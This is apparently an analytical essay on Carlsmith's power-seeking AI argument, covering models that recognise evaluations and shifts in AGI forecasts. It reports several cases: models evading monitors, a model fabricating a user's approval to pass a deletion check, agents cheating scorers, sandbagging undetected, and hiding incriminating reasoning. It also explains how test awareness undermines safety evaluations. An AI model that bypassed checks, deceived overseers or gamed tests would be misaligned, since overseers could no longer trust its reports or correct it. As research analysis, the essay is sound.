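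These models were answering a direct question, whereas Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for the same distinction inside six models whose weights are public. They took 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and calculated the average difference in each model's internal activity. In all six models, this difference separated real users' messages from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. A control with random directions suggests that the signal is specific to this distinction, although the messages and the benchmark also differ in style and subject.

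At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of test awareness, and the internal signal was a poor predictor of which answers did. Heidari and colleagues could examine the Olmo models at several stages of training. The signal was present before these models were trained as assistants, and further training strengthened it. A model can apparently learn a good deal about what tests look like just by learning to predict text.

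### Knowing about power and planning with it

Today's leading models were trained on a lot of text about computing power and shutdown, and can give fluent answers to Carlsmith's two check questions. But a model could still ignore those answers when it plans, just as someone can know that a loan would help their business and never think of asking for one.

The Situational Awareness Dataset and the transcript-sorting tests are questionable evidence of strategic awareness. In the sorting tests, the model reads a finished conversation and gives a verdict that affects nothing else. Li and colleagues distinguish this ability from a model's tendency to consider, unprompted, whether it is being tested and to act on its conclusion. They did not try to measure that tendency.

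Other evidence partly answers the objection. Carlsmith judges both planning and strategic awareness by whether they help predict what a system does. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering or removing models' internal signal for recognising tests changed their behaviour on safety tests. So what a model registers about its circumstances can affect what it does, as well as what it says when asked.

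Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports evidence that involves actual plans. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's testing, published at release.) In one set of 24 tasks, Anthropic told Mythos 5.1 to do an ordinary job and a harmful side job without arousing the suspicion of a second AI system monitoring it. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 16–17% of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning and about 25% of the time when the monitor couldn't. To do this, a model has to anticipate what its overseer will notice. Because Anthropic ordered the deception, the result isn't evidence about the model's motives, but it still bears on strategic awareness, which is an ability.

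Anthropic also found a case in its own everyday use of Fable 5.1 that is close to Carlsmith's question about computing power. A deletion would free up computing power that a user's experiment needed, but a check required the user's explicit approval first. The model passed the check with a made-up quotation from the user. Its plan required knowing what the extra computing power would make possible and which human control blocked the deletion. The model was pursuing the user's experiment, not a project of its own, and Anthropic's monitoring flagged such workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of completions.

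The July attack on Hugging Face is an example on a much larger scale. METR concluded in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that OpenAI's agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the scorer in their test worked. The agents had drawn a conclusion about their situation and built a long, elaborate plan on it.

These examples still don't meet the full condition, because a model can work out that a deletion will free some processors without having any view on what money or political influence would bring it over ten years. None of these tests scores how well a model's plans anticipate such effects. Carlsmith accepted that strategic awareness comes in degrees, so current agents seem to have some of it, but how much is enough remains undefined.

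In 2021 he thought that existing AI systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. He attributed this partly to the limits of what people could then build, but he also thought it might be a sign that the economically important systems of the future would lack them too. That evidence is now much weaker, because companies sell agents that plan, and an agent working in a company's computer systems does its job better if it keeps track of permissions, budgets and who has to approve what.

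### Why the scores don't give a date

Forecasters can extrapolate time horizons because METR measures every model in the same unit, but researchers who study test recognition count different things in different settings. Some of the best-known figures show how often models reason explicitly about tests or graders. These include a joint result from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and a later Apollo result for GPT-6 Astra that the news site Forkast reported.

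| Model | What the researchers counted | Result | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Runs of scheming tests with reasoning about evaluation | up to a third | Apollo, cited by Li and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Stated test awareness, from earlier to later in training | 20% to 80% | Anthropic, cited by Li and colleagues |
| An OpenAI model | Reasoning about being tested, over one training run | 2% to 20.6% | Apollo and OpenAI |
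| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Long coding tasks, early in reinforcement learning, with reasoning about a grader nobody had mentioned | more than half | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | The same reasoning in alignment-related tasks, at the end of training | about 5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | Samples with test awareness at high reasoning effort | 41.1% | Forkast |

The two figures for Mythos 5.1 differ by a factor of ten or more because they come from different tasks, so a trend line through the column would be misleading. During training, the rate rose about tenfold in the run that Apollo and OpenAI studied, but in Mythos 5.1's run it started high and stayed roughly level after Anthropic adjusted for task type and length.

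Anthropic's other reports from 2026 suggest that test awareness is generally increasing. In June it described test awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized", and found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models. But the direction of change can depend on the measure. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi points out that Opus 4.8 voiced test awareness more often than its recent predecessors, while data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, showed the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong.

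AUROC is at least a common measure, but it can't rise above 1, and a model that reached 1 would only have sorted one collection of transcripts perfectly. Nobody has said what AUROC would correspond to strategic awareness. The score also depends heavily on the researchers' choices. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen for one model can lower another's score by up to 0.08, which is more than the 0.05 difference between the oldest and newest OpenAI models they tested.

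It is easier to settle whether machines can have a property at all than when powerful agents will arrive, because one clear example is enough. If a model uses facts about its own circumstances in a plan, even unreliably, that shows a machine can do this. But an agent completing one-hour tasks doesn't show whether any agent will ever complete month-long ones.

The effect on Carlsmith's first premise is still small, because few people doubted this part of it. Suppose a reader puts the chance of APS systems by 2070 at 65% and gives 3 of the remaining 35 points to futures where capable planners exist but never develop a usable understanding of their own situation. Ruling out those futures would raise the 65% to 68% at most. The tests don't change the chance of a permanent halt, which made up most of the "never" probability in the earlier example. They also don't show whether a model's grasp of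 its immediate surroundings will broaden into an understanding of power in general.

The results do affect timing in one way. An APS system needs all three properties, so it can't arrive until the last of them does. Strategic awareness might have delayed these systems if it had needed its own line of research, but models have learned to recognize tests as a by-product of ordinary training, which makes such a delay less likely. That is a reason to remove some late dates from a forecast, but it doesn't show how soon the systems will be able to do the work on Carlsmith's list.

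### When a model recognises the test

Much of what researchers know about AI systems' motives comes from artificial situations, such as ones that give a model a chance to deceive its user or escape its restrictions. The results are informative if the model would behave the same way in real use. Li and colleagues list several ways in which recognizing a test could change a model's behavior. The model might behave well because it knows it is being tested, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences. It might also hide its abilities or use its knowledge of the test to cheat.

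Even imperfect recognition of tests could matter a great deal. A model might misbehave only when it rates a conversation as very unlikely to be a test. If its ratings of tests and of real conversations follow bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUROC of 0.89 could misbehave in 28% of real conversations but only 1% of tests. With an AUROC of 0.76, it could misbehave in 9% of real conversations at the same 1% rate in tests. These figures assume that a model can judge a conversation as well while taking part in it as it can from a complete transcript. That is probably too generous, because the model has seen less of the conversation when it has to act.

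Another invented example shows how this affects the evidence about motives. Suppose the starting probability that a model would seek power, given a real opportunity, is 20%. A model without this tendency passes a certain test 95% of the time. A power-seeking model passes only 20% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test, and always passes if it does.

| Chance that a power-seeking model recognises the test | Its chance of passing | Likelihood ratio of a pass, in favour of "not power-seeking" | Probability of power-seeking after a pass |
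| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 20% | 4.8 | 5% |
| 50% | 60% | 1.6 | 14% |
| 90% | 92% | 1.03 | 19% |

In the last row, the pass is almost worthless. Repeating the test wouldn't help much if the model recognises every version of it.

Bad results also become less informative. Anthropic examined an early version of Mythos 5.1 with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. In some transcripts, the translations suggested that the model regarded the situation as fake and took a forbidden action anyway. It might or might not have behaved better if it had thought the situation was real. When a model recognizes a test, its motives are therefore harder to judge, and they could be better or worse than they look.

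Models also mistake real work for tests. When Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding sessions, the average "test" score was about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, though asking may have made the models more suspicious. A model that wrongly concludes it is in a simulation may take less care. Anthropic now measures how often its models take dangerous actions after reaching that conclusion, and found that Mythos 5.1 did so much less often than Mythos 5.

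In September OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that an absence of failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable, and that readers should consider that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give any verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model too often talked about being tested.

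The consequences for the capability premise are milder. A model that deliberately underperforms makes the autonomy scores too low, and one that cheats, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests, makes them too high. Anthropic looked for deliberate underperformance in 800 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests and found no sign of it. Testers can also check whether a program works without knowing the model's motive for writing it, which they can't check by testing the program.

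### How well the remedies work

Test designers can start by finding out which tests models can recognize as tests, and Li and colleagues built their software for this purpose. Many common benchmarks are recognizable, with three leading models giving average "test" scores above 0.83 across a range of them. These results help designers decide which tests to replace, but they rely on the models answering honestly. A model could conceal its awareness by giving wrong answers, and Li and colleagues say that neither they nor anyone before them has tested for this.

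To make tests more realistic, researchers at OpenAI proposed taking real conversations, removing the last reply and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues tried a version that replaced up to nine messages. Conversations originally written by Claude models still looked more like real use than those by GPT or Gemini models, whichever model judged them. Traces of the original model therefore remain after the rewriting and can distort the measurement. Li and colleagues recommend using real conversations from the same model family as the model under test, but a developer testing a new model before release may not have suitable ones.

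Reading a model's written reasoning reveals that it knows it is being tested only if it writes that down. Apollo found that models that don't reason before answering mentioned tests less than 1% of the time, but they didn't obviously behave as if they were unaware of being tested. This method may also be getting weaker. OpenAI reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When told to underperform without attracting attention, Astra could do so undetected.

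Examining the model's internal activity sometimes avoids this difficulty. In one of Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5.1 spent many simulated months supporting a user who had become heavily dependent on it. It behaved well, declining to make the user's major decisions and encouraging contact with friends and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned grading, yet translations of its internal activity repeatedly described a scored exercise. Anthropic used the translation tool mainly on transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, so the findings show that the model sometimes recognizes a test without saying so, but not how often.

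Researchers can also try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested and see whether it still behaves well. If it does, the good behaviour probably didn't depend on knowing about the test. But it is hard to tell whether the suppression worked. Heidari and colleagues made models talk about tests more by strengthening the internal signal, though the effect was over three times as large in the smaller Olmo model as in the larger one. Weakening the signal didn't consistently make them talk about tests less, perhaps because they rarely did to begin with. Changing the signal too much could damage a model, and one began returning empty answers. Outside researchers can't use the method on closed models because it requires access to their internals.

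Developers can avoid artificial tests by watching what models do in real use. Anthropic's discovery about the invented quotation came from such monitoring, and OpenAI now uses software tools to monitor all of Astra's external work for signs of misalignment. Forkast reports that Astra is easier than its predecessor to monitor from its actions alone, which partly makes up for its less revealing reasoning. But a model may reason about monitors as well as tests, and Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic has tested at evading monitors when told to.

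Real use also rarely gives a model a chance to gain lasting power over anyone, so thousands of hours of well-behaved office work are weak evidence about what it would do with one. Researchers have to stage such a chance, and a test that dramatic is probably one of the easiest for a model to recognise.

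## What forecasters changed as scores rose

Most people who publish forecasts of powerful AI have moved their dates earlier since 2021. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find this shift in expert surveys, on forecasting platforms and in models based on computing power. They argue that agreement between independent methods makes the evidence stronger. The methods aren't very independent, though, because forecasters read one another's work. In an analysis written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Rose Hadshar quotes teams in a 2022 forecasting tournament that cited Metaculus, Cotra and a survey of AI researchers to support their own dates.

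If a survey reports only the year in which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, an earlier year could mean that respondents expect the systems sooner or that fewer of them doubt the systems will ever come. Researchers can tell these apart by offering "never" as an answer or by asking for the chance of arrival and the date separately, but few have done either.

### Who ticks "never"

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent about 550 people a survey asking when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. For each probability, people could pick a year up to 5000 or tick "never". Of the 170 who replied, two (1.2%) ticked "never" for 10%, seven (4.1%) for 50% and 28 (16.5%) for 90% (Müller and Bostrom, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016).

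Someone who ticks "never" for 90% believes the chance of arrival will never reach 90%. If everyone answered consistently, about 84% of respondents gave eventual arrival a probability of at least 90%. Another 12% put it between 50% and 90%, 3% between 10% and 50%, and 1% below 10%.

Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their average dates. Their median year for a 90% chance, 2075, is based only on the 142 answers that named a year. Counting the 28 "never" answers as later than any year would move the median later, to about the 60th percentile of the dated answers.

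Müller and Bostrom also asked, on the same form, which research approaches might contribute most to such a machine, and 17.8% of respondents, or about 30 people, selected "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Anyone who meant that literally should also have ticked "never" for a 10% chance, but only two people did. Perhaps some of the 30 or so meant that no *single* method would be enough. Either way, the number of people who seem to believe such a machine will never arrive depends a good deal on how researchers offer that option.

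The respondents also had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". That excludes catastrophes and probably bans, which made up most of the "never" probability in the earlier illustrative update. A ban is plausible. In a survey of AI researchers reported by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

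Müller and Bostrom also published an older poll from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College. Of 123 people, 41% said machines would never be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, four of them (3.9%) said AGI was unachievable, while 22.3% said it already existed.

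The drop in "never" answers from 41% in 2006 to 4% in the Cybernews survey two decades later doesn't show that progress changed people's minds, because the two surveys asked different questions. The 2006 question required every aspect of human intelligence, which some people may have taken to include consciousness. Cybernews asked only about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, years before METR measured any time horizons, only about 4% thought the chance of eventual arrival was below one half. Rising scores therefore probably persuaded few people who answer such surveys that powerful AI would eventually arrive, since most already thought it would.

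The Cybernews poll shows that a milder kind of doubt is still common. Just over half of the researchers (52.4%) thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19.4% were sure that current methods were enough. Yet 66% said that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 19 of the 103 must have said this and also that AGI needs a breakthrough. For nearly all of these researchers, doubts about current methods are about when AGI will arrive, not whether it will.

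### One date for two beliefs

The best-known series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has questioned AI researchers four times since 2016. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) kept nearly all the questions from 2016 and 2022, which makes the dates easier to compare. The 2024 edition appeared only in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) summarises it. These are the years in which the combined forecasts reach 50%:

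| Year of survey | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years to 18. The largest drop came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included ChatGPT's release. The expected date for machines that can do every occupation first moved 26 years later and then 66 years earlier.

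AI Impacts collected the answers behind the latest figures in December 2024, two months before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a one-hour time horizon. The figures therefore can't reflect the later rise to 16 hours. About 10% of the people invited replied, and 1,580 answers remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. It thinks its sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which it drew its list.

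Any of these dates could have moved earlier because forecasters expected powerful AI sooner, because they thought it more likely to arrive at all, or both. In the earlier lognormal example, raising the probability of eventual arrival from 60% to 90% brought the 50% date forward by 30 years, more than the whole 19-year shift in the "every task" column. Few researchers are likely to have changed their minds in this way, since few of Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave eventual arrival a low probability, but the AI Impacts dates don't rule it out.

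As in 2016, the dates depend heavily on whether AI Impacts asks for a number of years or for a probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers from 2023. The median answers were:

| Milestone | Asked for a number of years | Asked for a probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every task | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
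| Every occupation | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

For the first milestone, the choice of question alone moves the forecast for a 50% chance from 20 years away to 40. Asking about occupations instead of tasks makes an even larger difference, and AI Impacts says it isn't clear why. The occupation question asks only whether people could build machines to do the work. Sarma and colleagues describe it as also requiring economic deployment, which would explain part of the gap if it were true.

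When AI Impacts asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of automating every occupation, the median answer was 70 years and the average was about 784,000. At least a few people must have typed figures in the millions. Respondents had to enter a number, so these figures may have been their way of writing "never".

The standard analysis then erases much of this doubt. It fits a gamma distribution to each person's three answers, and because that curve always reaches 100% eventually, it treats anyone who doubts that the milestone will ever come as expecting it late. It can even erase doubt that people state explicitly. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The lost 10% was the most informative part of that answer for judging whether the milestone might never come, although Adamczewski found that a more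 flexible curve changes the combined dates only slightly.

Adamczewski's histograms show disagreement that a single date hides. Many respondents' curves put the probability of automating every occupation by 2080 or 2100 near zero, and many others put it near 100%. A majority are almost certain it will happen by 2500, but a sizeable minority are not. Forecasts for automating every *task* show no such split. He suggests reporting two points on the curve instead of one. Combining both milestones and taking medians, he gets a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

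### Asking whether, then when

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the two questions separately in the eighth round of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. LEAP regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with *superforecasters*, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters earned that record on questions that resolved fairly quickly, so nobody knows how well they forecast the year 2100. The institute published the round's results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

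Panelists first estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming it does. To count as AGI, a system must be commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

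The median expert gave an 80% chance that powerful AI agents would arrive before 2100. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If we spread the remaining 20 percentage points evenly between 2065 and 2100, the chance by the end of 2070 is about 63%.

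That is very close to the 65% Carlsmith gave in 2021 for APS systems, which need fewer abilities than the panel's AGI but must also plan with strategic awareness.

The products are approximate, because the median of a set of products isn't usually the product of the medians. If three panelists give AGI a 60%, 80% and 95% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 50%, 20% and 90% chance of arriving by 2050, the medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each panelist's two answers gives a 30%, 16% and 86% chance of AGI by 2050, with a median of 30%. The Institute could find the exact figures by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

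The remaining 20% includes arrival after this century, in 2110 for example, and futures in which most panelists refuse to call a system AGI even though it meets the definition, so it isn't the probability that AGI never arrives. The panel's question separates whether AGI arrives this century from when it does, which is more than most surveys do, but it doesn't cover whether AGI will ever arrive.

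### Superforecasters in 2022 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute had asked a similar question in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, 169 people, 80 of them superforecasters, made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT was released. Hadshar reports that one question asked for the chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2030, 2050 or 2100. Comparing those answers with the 2026 panel's gives the most direct evidence of what changed as scores rose.

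| Group | By about 2050 | By 2100 | Share of this century's arrivals by about 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 20.5% | 74.8% | 27% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 40% (by 2047) | 80% | 50% |
| Experts, 2022 | 45.5% | 85% | 54% |
| Experts, 2026 | 40% | 80% | 50% |

The superforecasters roughly doubled the probability they gave to powerful AI arriving by mid-century, raising it by about 20 percentage points from 2022. About 14 of those points came from the second half of the century and only 5 from "after 2100 or never", so their probability of arrival by 2100 barely changed.

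A probability of 75% can't double, so comparing proportional increases slightly understates the change for the later date. Odds have no upper limit, and measured that way the forecast for the earlier date still changed much more. The odds of arrival by mid-century rose about 2.6-fold, while the odds of arrival by 2100 rose about 1.3-fold.

Even the 5 points may not reflect a change in the probability that AGI ever arrives. The superforecasters' four numbers fit two lognormal curves that both reach 100%, one for 2022 with a median wait of 49 years and one for 2026 with a median of 28 years and a wider spread. Curves in which the probability of eventual arrival rises from 85% to 95% fit equally well. If the two questions are comparable, the answers are strong evidence that superforecasters changed their view of when AGI will arrive, but almost no evidence that they changed their view of whether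 it ever will.

The experts' figures fell slightly at both dates, but too few experts answered the question in 2022 to show that they became more sceptical. There were only 12 to 15 of them, including just five specialists in the field, so two or three different participants could shift the median by several points. The superforecasters' move to almost exactly where the experts already were is more informative.

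### How much the wording could explain

Bostrom's verdict and the panel's majority are different tests, because Bostrom could call a system AGI even if it cost a hundred times as much as human labour, while the panel's definition would exclude it. A footnote in the 2026 results also describes the milestone as beating "top human performance", a higher standard than the 90th percentile, so the panelists may not all have had the same system in mind.

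A follow-up to the tournament shows how large such effects can be. Between November 2022 and February 2023, the Institute asked participants for the chance of AGI by 2070, this time defining AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour, or a transformation just as profound. The median superforecaster gave 13%. In the tournament, superforecasters had given 20.5% by *2050*, and a straight line between their figures for 2050 and 2100 passes through about 42% in 2070.

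The 29-point gap between superforecasters' tournament and follow-up forecasts is larger than the change between 2022 and 2026, and it appeared within a few months. Some of the gap may reflect a difference in who answered, since only about 30 of the 78 superforecasters in the follow-up had answered the tournament question. The follow-up also didn't reward accuracy or include discussion with teammates. Experts' forecasts were lower in the follow-up too, at 25% by 2070 compared with 45.5% by 2050 in the tournament, despite the later deadline. Comparing answers to differently worded questions can easily suggest a trend that doesn't exist.

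The Institute's habit of asking what panelists will say has also drawn criticism. In an earlier round it asked what percentage of the panel would describe progress up to 2030 as "rapid", then reported the average answer, 23%, as if it were the chance of rapid progress. A pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, titotal, pointed out that the two are different. Someone who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and expects the panel to be wrong one time in ten whether or not progress is rapid, should put the chance of a "rapid" verdict at 28%. The expected percentage of panelists who choose "rapid" is a third quantity. The Institute corrected its report but defended such questions on the grounds that it can score them later.

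The 2026 question about AGI avoids the worst of this problem, since panelists give the probability of a definite event, a majority verdict. But their answers still combine their beliefs about AI with their beliefs about the panel. If panelists expect the majority to be wrong one time in ten, someone who reports 80% believes there is an 87.5% chance that AGI will really exist by 2100, and someone who reports 40% believes there is a 37.5% chance.

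Applying the same error rate to Bostrom's verdict in 2022 changes the superforecasters' starting figures from 20.5% to 13% for mid-century and from 74.8% to 81% for 2100. The mid-century figure then rises by about 24 points and the 2100 figure by 6 or 7, much as before. If they trusted Bostrom completely and distrusted only the panel, however, the 2100 figure rises by 13 points. The mid-century figure still rises more, but by a smaller margin.

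Better evidence comes from asking the same people the same question twice. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters predicted how much AI would affect society by 2040. They used a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

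As in the comparison of 2022 with 2026, the superforecasters moved further and ended up close to the experts. Here, neither a new definition nor a new group of people can explain the change. But the averages don't show how much individual forecasts moved in both directions. Of the participants, 15% raised their forecast by more than a full point and 11% lowered it by as much. Because the question has a deadline of 2040, a higher answer could mean that forecasters expect AI to have a given effect sooner or a larger effect overall.

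### Forecasting the scores themselves

Panelists have also forecast test scores, and have usually guessed too low. Late in 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That was five of 15 problems, so the jump is less impressive than the percentage suggests. The Institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

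At the start of the spring 2026 survey, the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Naam puts the model's horizon at about 4 hours. The median expert also expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. If the horizon doubled every four months from 3.1 hours, it would reach eight hours in under half a year.

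Perhaps we should move the panelists' AGI dates somewhat earlier, but their answers suggest that they don't think the scores are strong evidence about when AGI will arrive. Experts expected AI systems to complete eight-hour software tasks fairly reliably by 2030, but put AGI, if it comes this century, at 2050. Superforecasters gave 2028 and 2047, also a gap of about two decades. A panelist who learns that the benchmark result will come three years early could move AGI three years earlier, or could decide that the benchmark was easier than it looked and leave the AGI date unchanged.

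### When dates move later

Forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, didn't all move earlier as scores rose. At the end of October 2022, its users expected "weakly general" AI in 2028 and a more demanding kind of AGI in 2040. In Metaculus's question list for July 2026, the forecast for the more demanding kind had moved about eight years earlier, to October 2032, but the forecast for weakly general AI was August 2028, the same year as before.

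Between November 2025 and July 2026, the Metaculus forecast date for weakly general AI moved later, although the longest measured time horizons roughly tripled. One cause may be the passage of time. If a forecaster expects a median wait of two years, with a log-standard deviation of 1, and eight months pass without an arrival, ruling out those months moves the median date four to five months later, provided nothing else changes. Scores that rise only as fast as the forecaster expected don't offset this. Some users may also doubt that anyone will soon test a system against all the fixed criteria Metaculus uses to decide the question.

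Forecasts from Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong track records, follow the superforecasters' pattern, though over a much shorter period. In 2022, eleven of its members gave AGI a 32% chance within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100. By January 2023, according to Hadshar, the team gave 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The team now gave AGI about the same chance of arriving within roughly seven years as it had given for 20, while its figure for 2100 rose by only 8 points.

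Here too, the definition of AGI had changed. In 2022 it meant AI that transforms the world about as much as cheap substitutes for all human labour would. In 2023 it meant a system that passes a demanding version of the Turing test, which could come years before any such transformation. The 2022 forecasts do offer one clue about whether AGI might never arrive. The same eleven people gave transformative AI an 81% chance by 2100 if no catastrophe came first, and gave AGI a 73% chance by then without that assumption. If they regarded the two milestones as equivalent, these figures imply about a 10% chance that a catastrophe would get in the way.

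Individual forecasters have moved in both directions too. In 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo expected AI that could replace 99% of remote workers very soon, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, expected it much later. The philosopher Toby Ord notes, in an essay published by Forethought in March 2026, that Kokotajlo's distribution had since shifted later and Erdil's earlier. Both men seem to have learned something about the timing, since evidence that only favoured early arrival wouldn't have moved Kokotajlo's distribution later.

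Kokotajlo soon changed direction. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his date for the Automated Coder more than a year earlier and reminded readers that the project had promised to update both ways. The project titled its November forecasts "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" (cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026). Naam, writing the same month, thought data from real work pointed the other way. He didn't blame the forecasters, who had lacked such data when they built their models, but argued that it was time to update.

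### The tails behind early medians

Even forecasters with early medians leave room for long delays. According to Ord, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years, until after 2050. Ord's median was 2038. His 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years, so he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive in the late 2120s or later, if at all.

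Ord's milestone is AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. This is a more powerful system than Carlsmith's first premise requires, but it is closer than most definitions of AGI to what the rest of his argument requires. If the two distributions include futures in which the systems never arrive, neither forecaster can give those futures more than a 10% probability.

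If we assume that the later half of each distribution is lognormal, Kokotajlo's figures give about a 95% chance of arrival by the end of 2070, and Ord's give a little under 80%. Most of the gap comes from the eight years between their medians. If Ord adopted Kokotajlo's median of 2030 and kept the relative width of his own upper tail, his chance for 2070 would rise to about 93%. Further good test results could still add around 20 points to Ord's figure for 2070, but no more than about 5 to Kokotajlo's, because his is already so close to 100%.

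## Where the uncertainty goes in the full risk argument

Twenty more percentage points on the capability premise would barely change Carlsmith's estimate of the overall risk. He multiplied the probabilities of his six premises:

*65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5.1%*

If the other five probabilities stay the same, raising the probability that APS systems will be possible by 2070 from 65% to 85% gives an overall risk of 6.7%, and raising it to 100% gives 7.9%. Even proof that these systems will be possible by then would add less than three points.

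| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Overall risk if this premise were certain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 7.9% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build | 40% | 12.8% |
| Power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 12.8% |
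| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

The premises about the difficulty of building safe systems and about damage from power-seeking are the *motivational premises*, because they concern what the systems would try to do. In Carlsmith's numbers, most of the uncertainty was outside the capability premise even before people grew surer of it. Taking logarithms turns the product of the probabilities into a sum and shows how much each premise contributes to the drop from 100% to 5%. The capability premise accounts for 15% of that drop, the two motivational premises together for 45%, and the loss of human power for 31%. That last premise depends both on what the systems would try to do and on whether people can stop them.

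### Why Carlsmith raised his estimate

By May 2022 Carlsmith's estimate was above 10%. Certainty about capability would have raised it only to 7.9%, so if he still treated the risk as a product of the premises' probabilities, he must have become more pessimistic about the later premises. If he kept the 65% for capability, the combined probability of the other five premises had to rise from 7.9% to more than 15%.

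Carlsmith explained the change in a 2023 essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*. Soon after publishing the report, he noticed that his numbers implied about a 92% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe even if APS systems were developed. He then imagined facing machines that surpassed people at science, strategy and persuasion, and expected to be "more than 8% scared". His estimate of the risk *given* such systems therefore seemed too low to him. The essay doesn't divide the increase among the later premises or attribute it to any test result. Carlsmith wondered whether he had seen enough worrying evidence to justify more than doubling his estimate, and allowed that he might just have been wrong in 2021.

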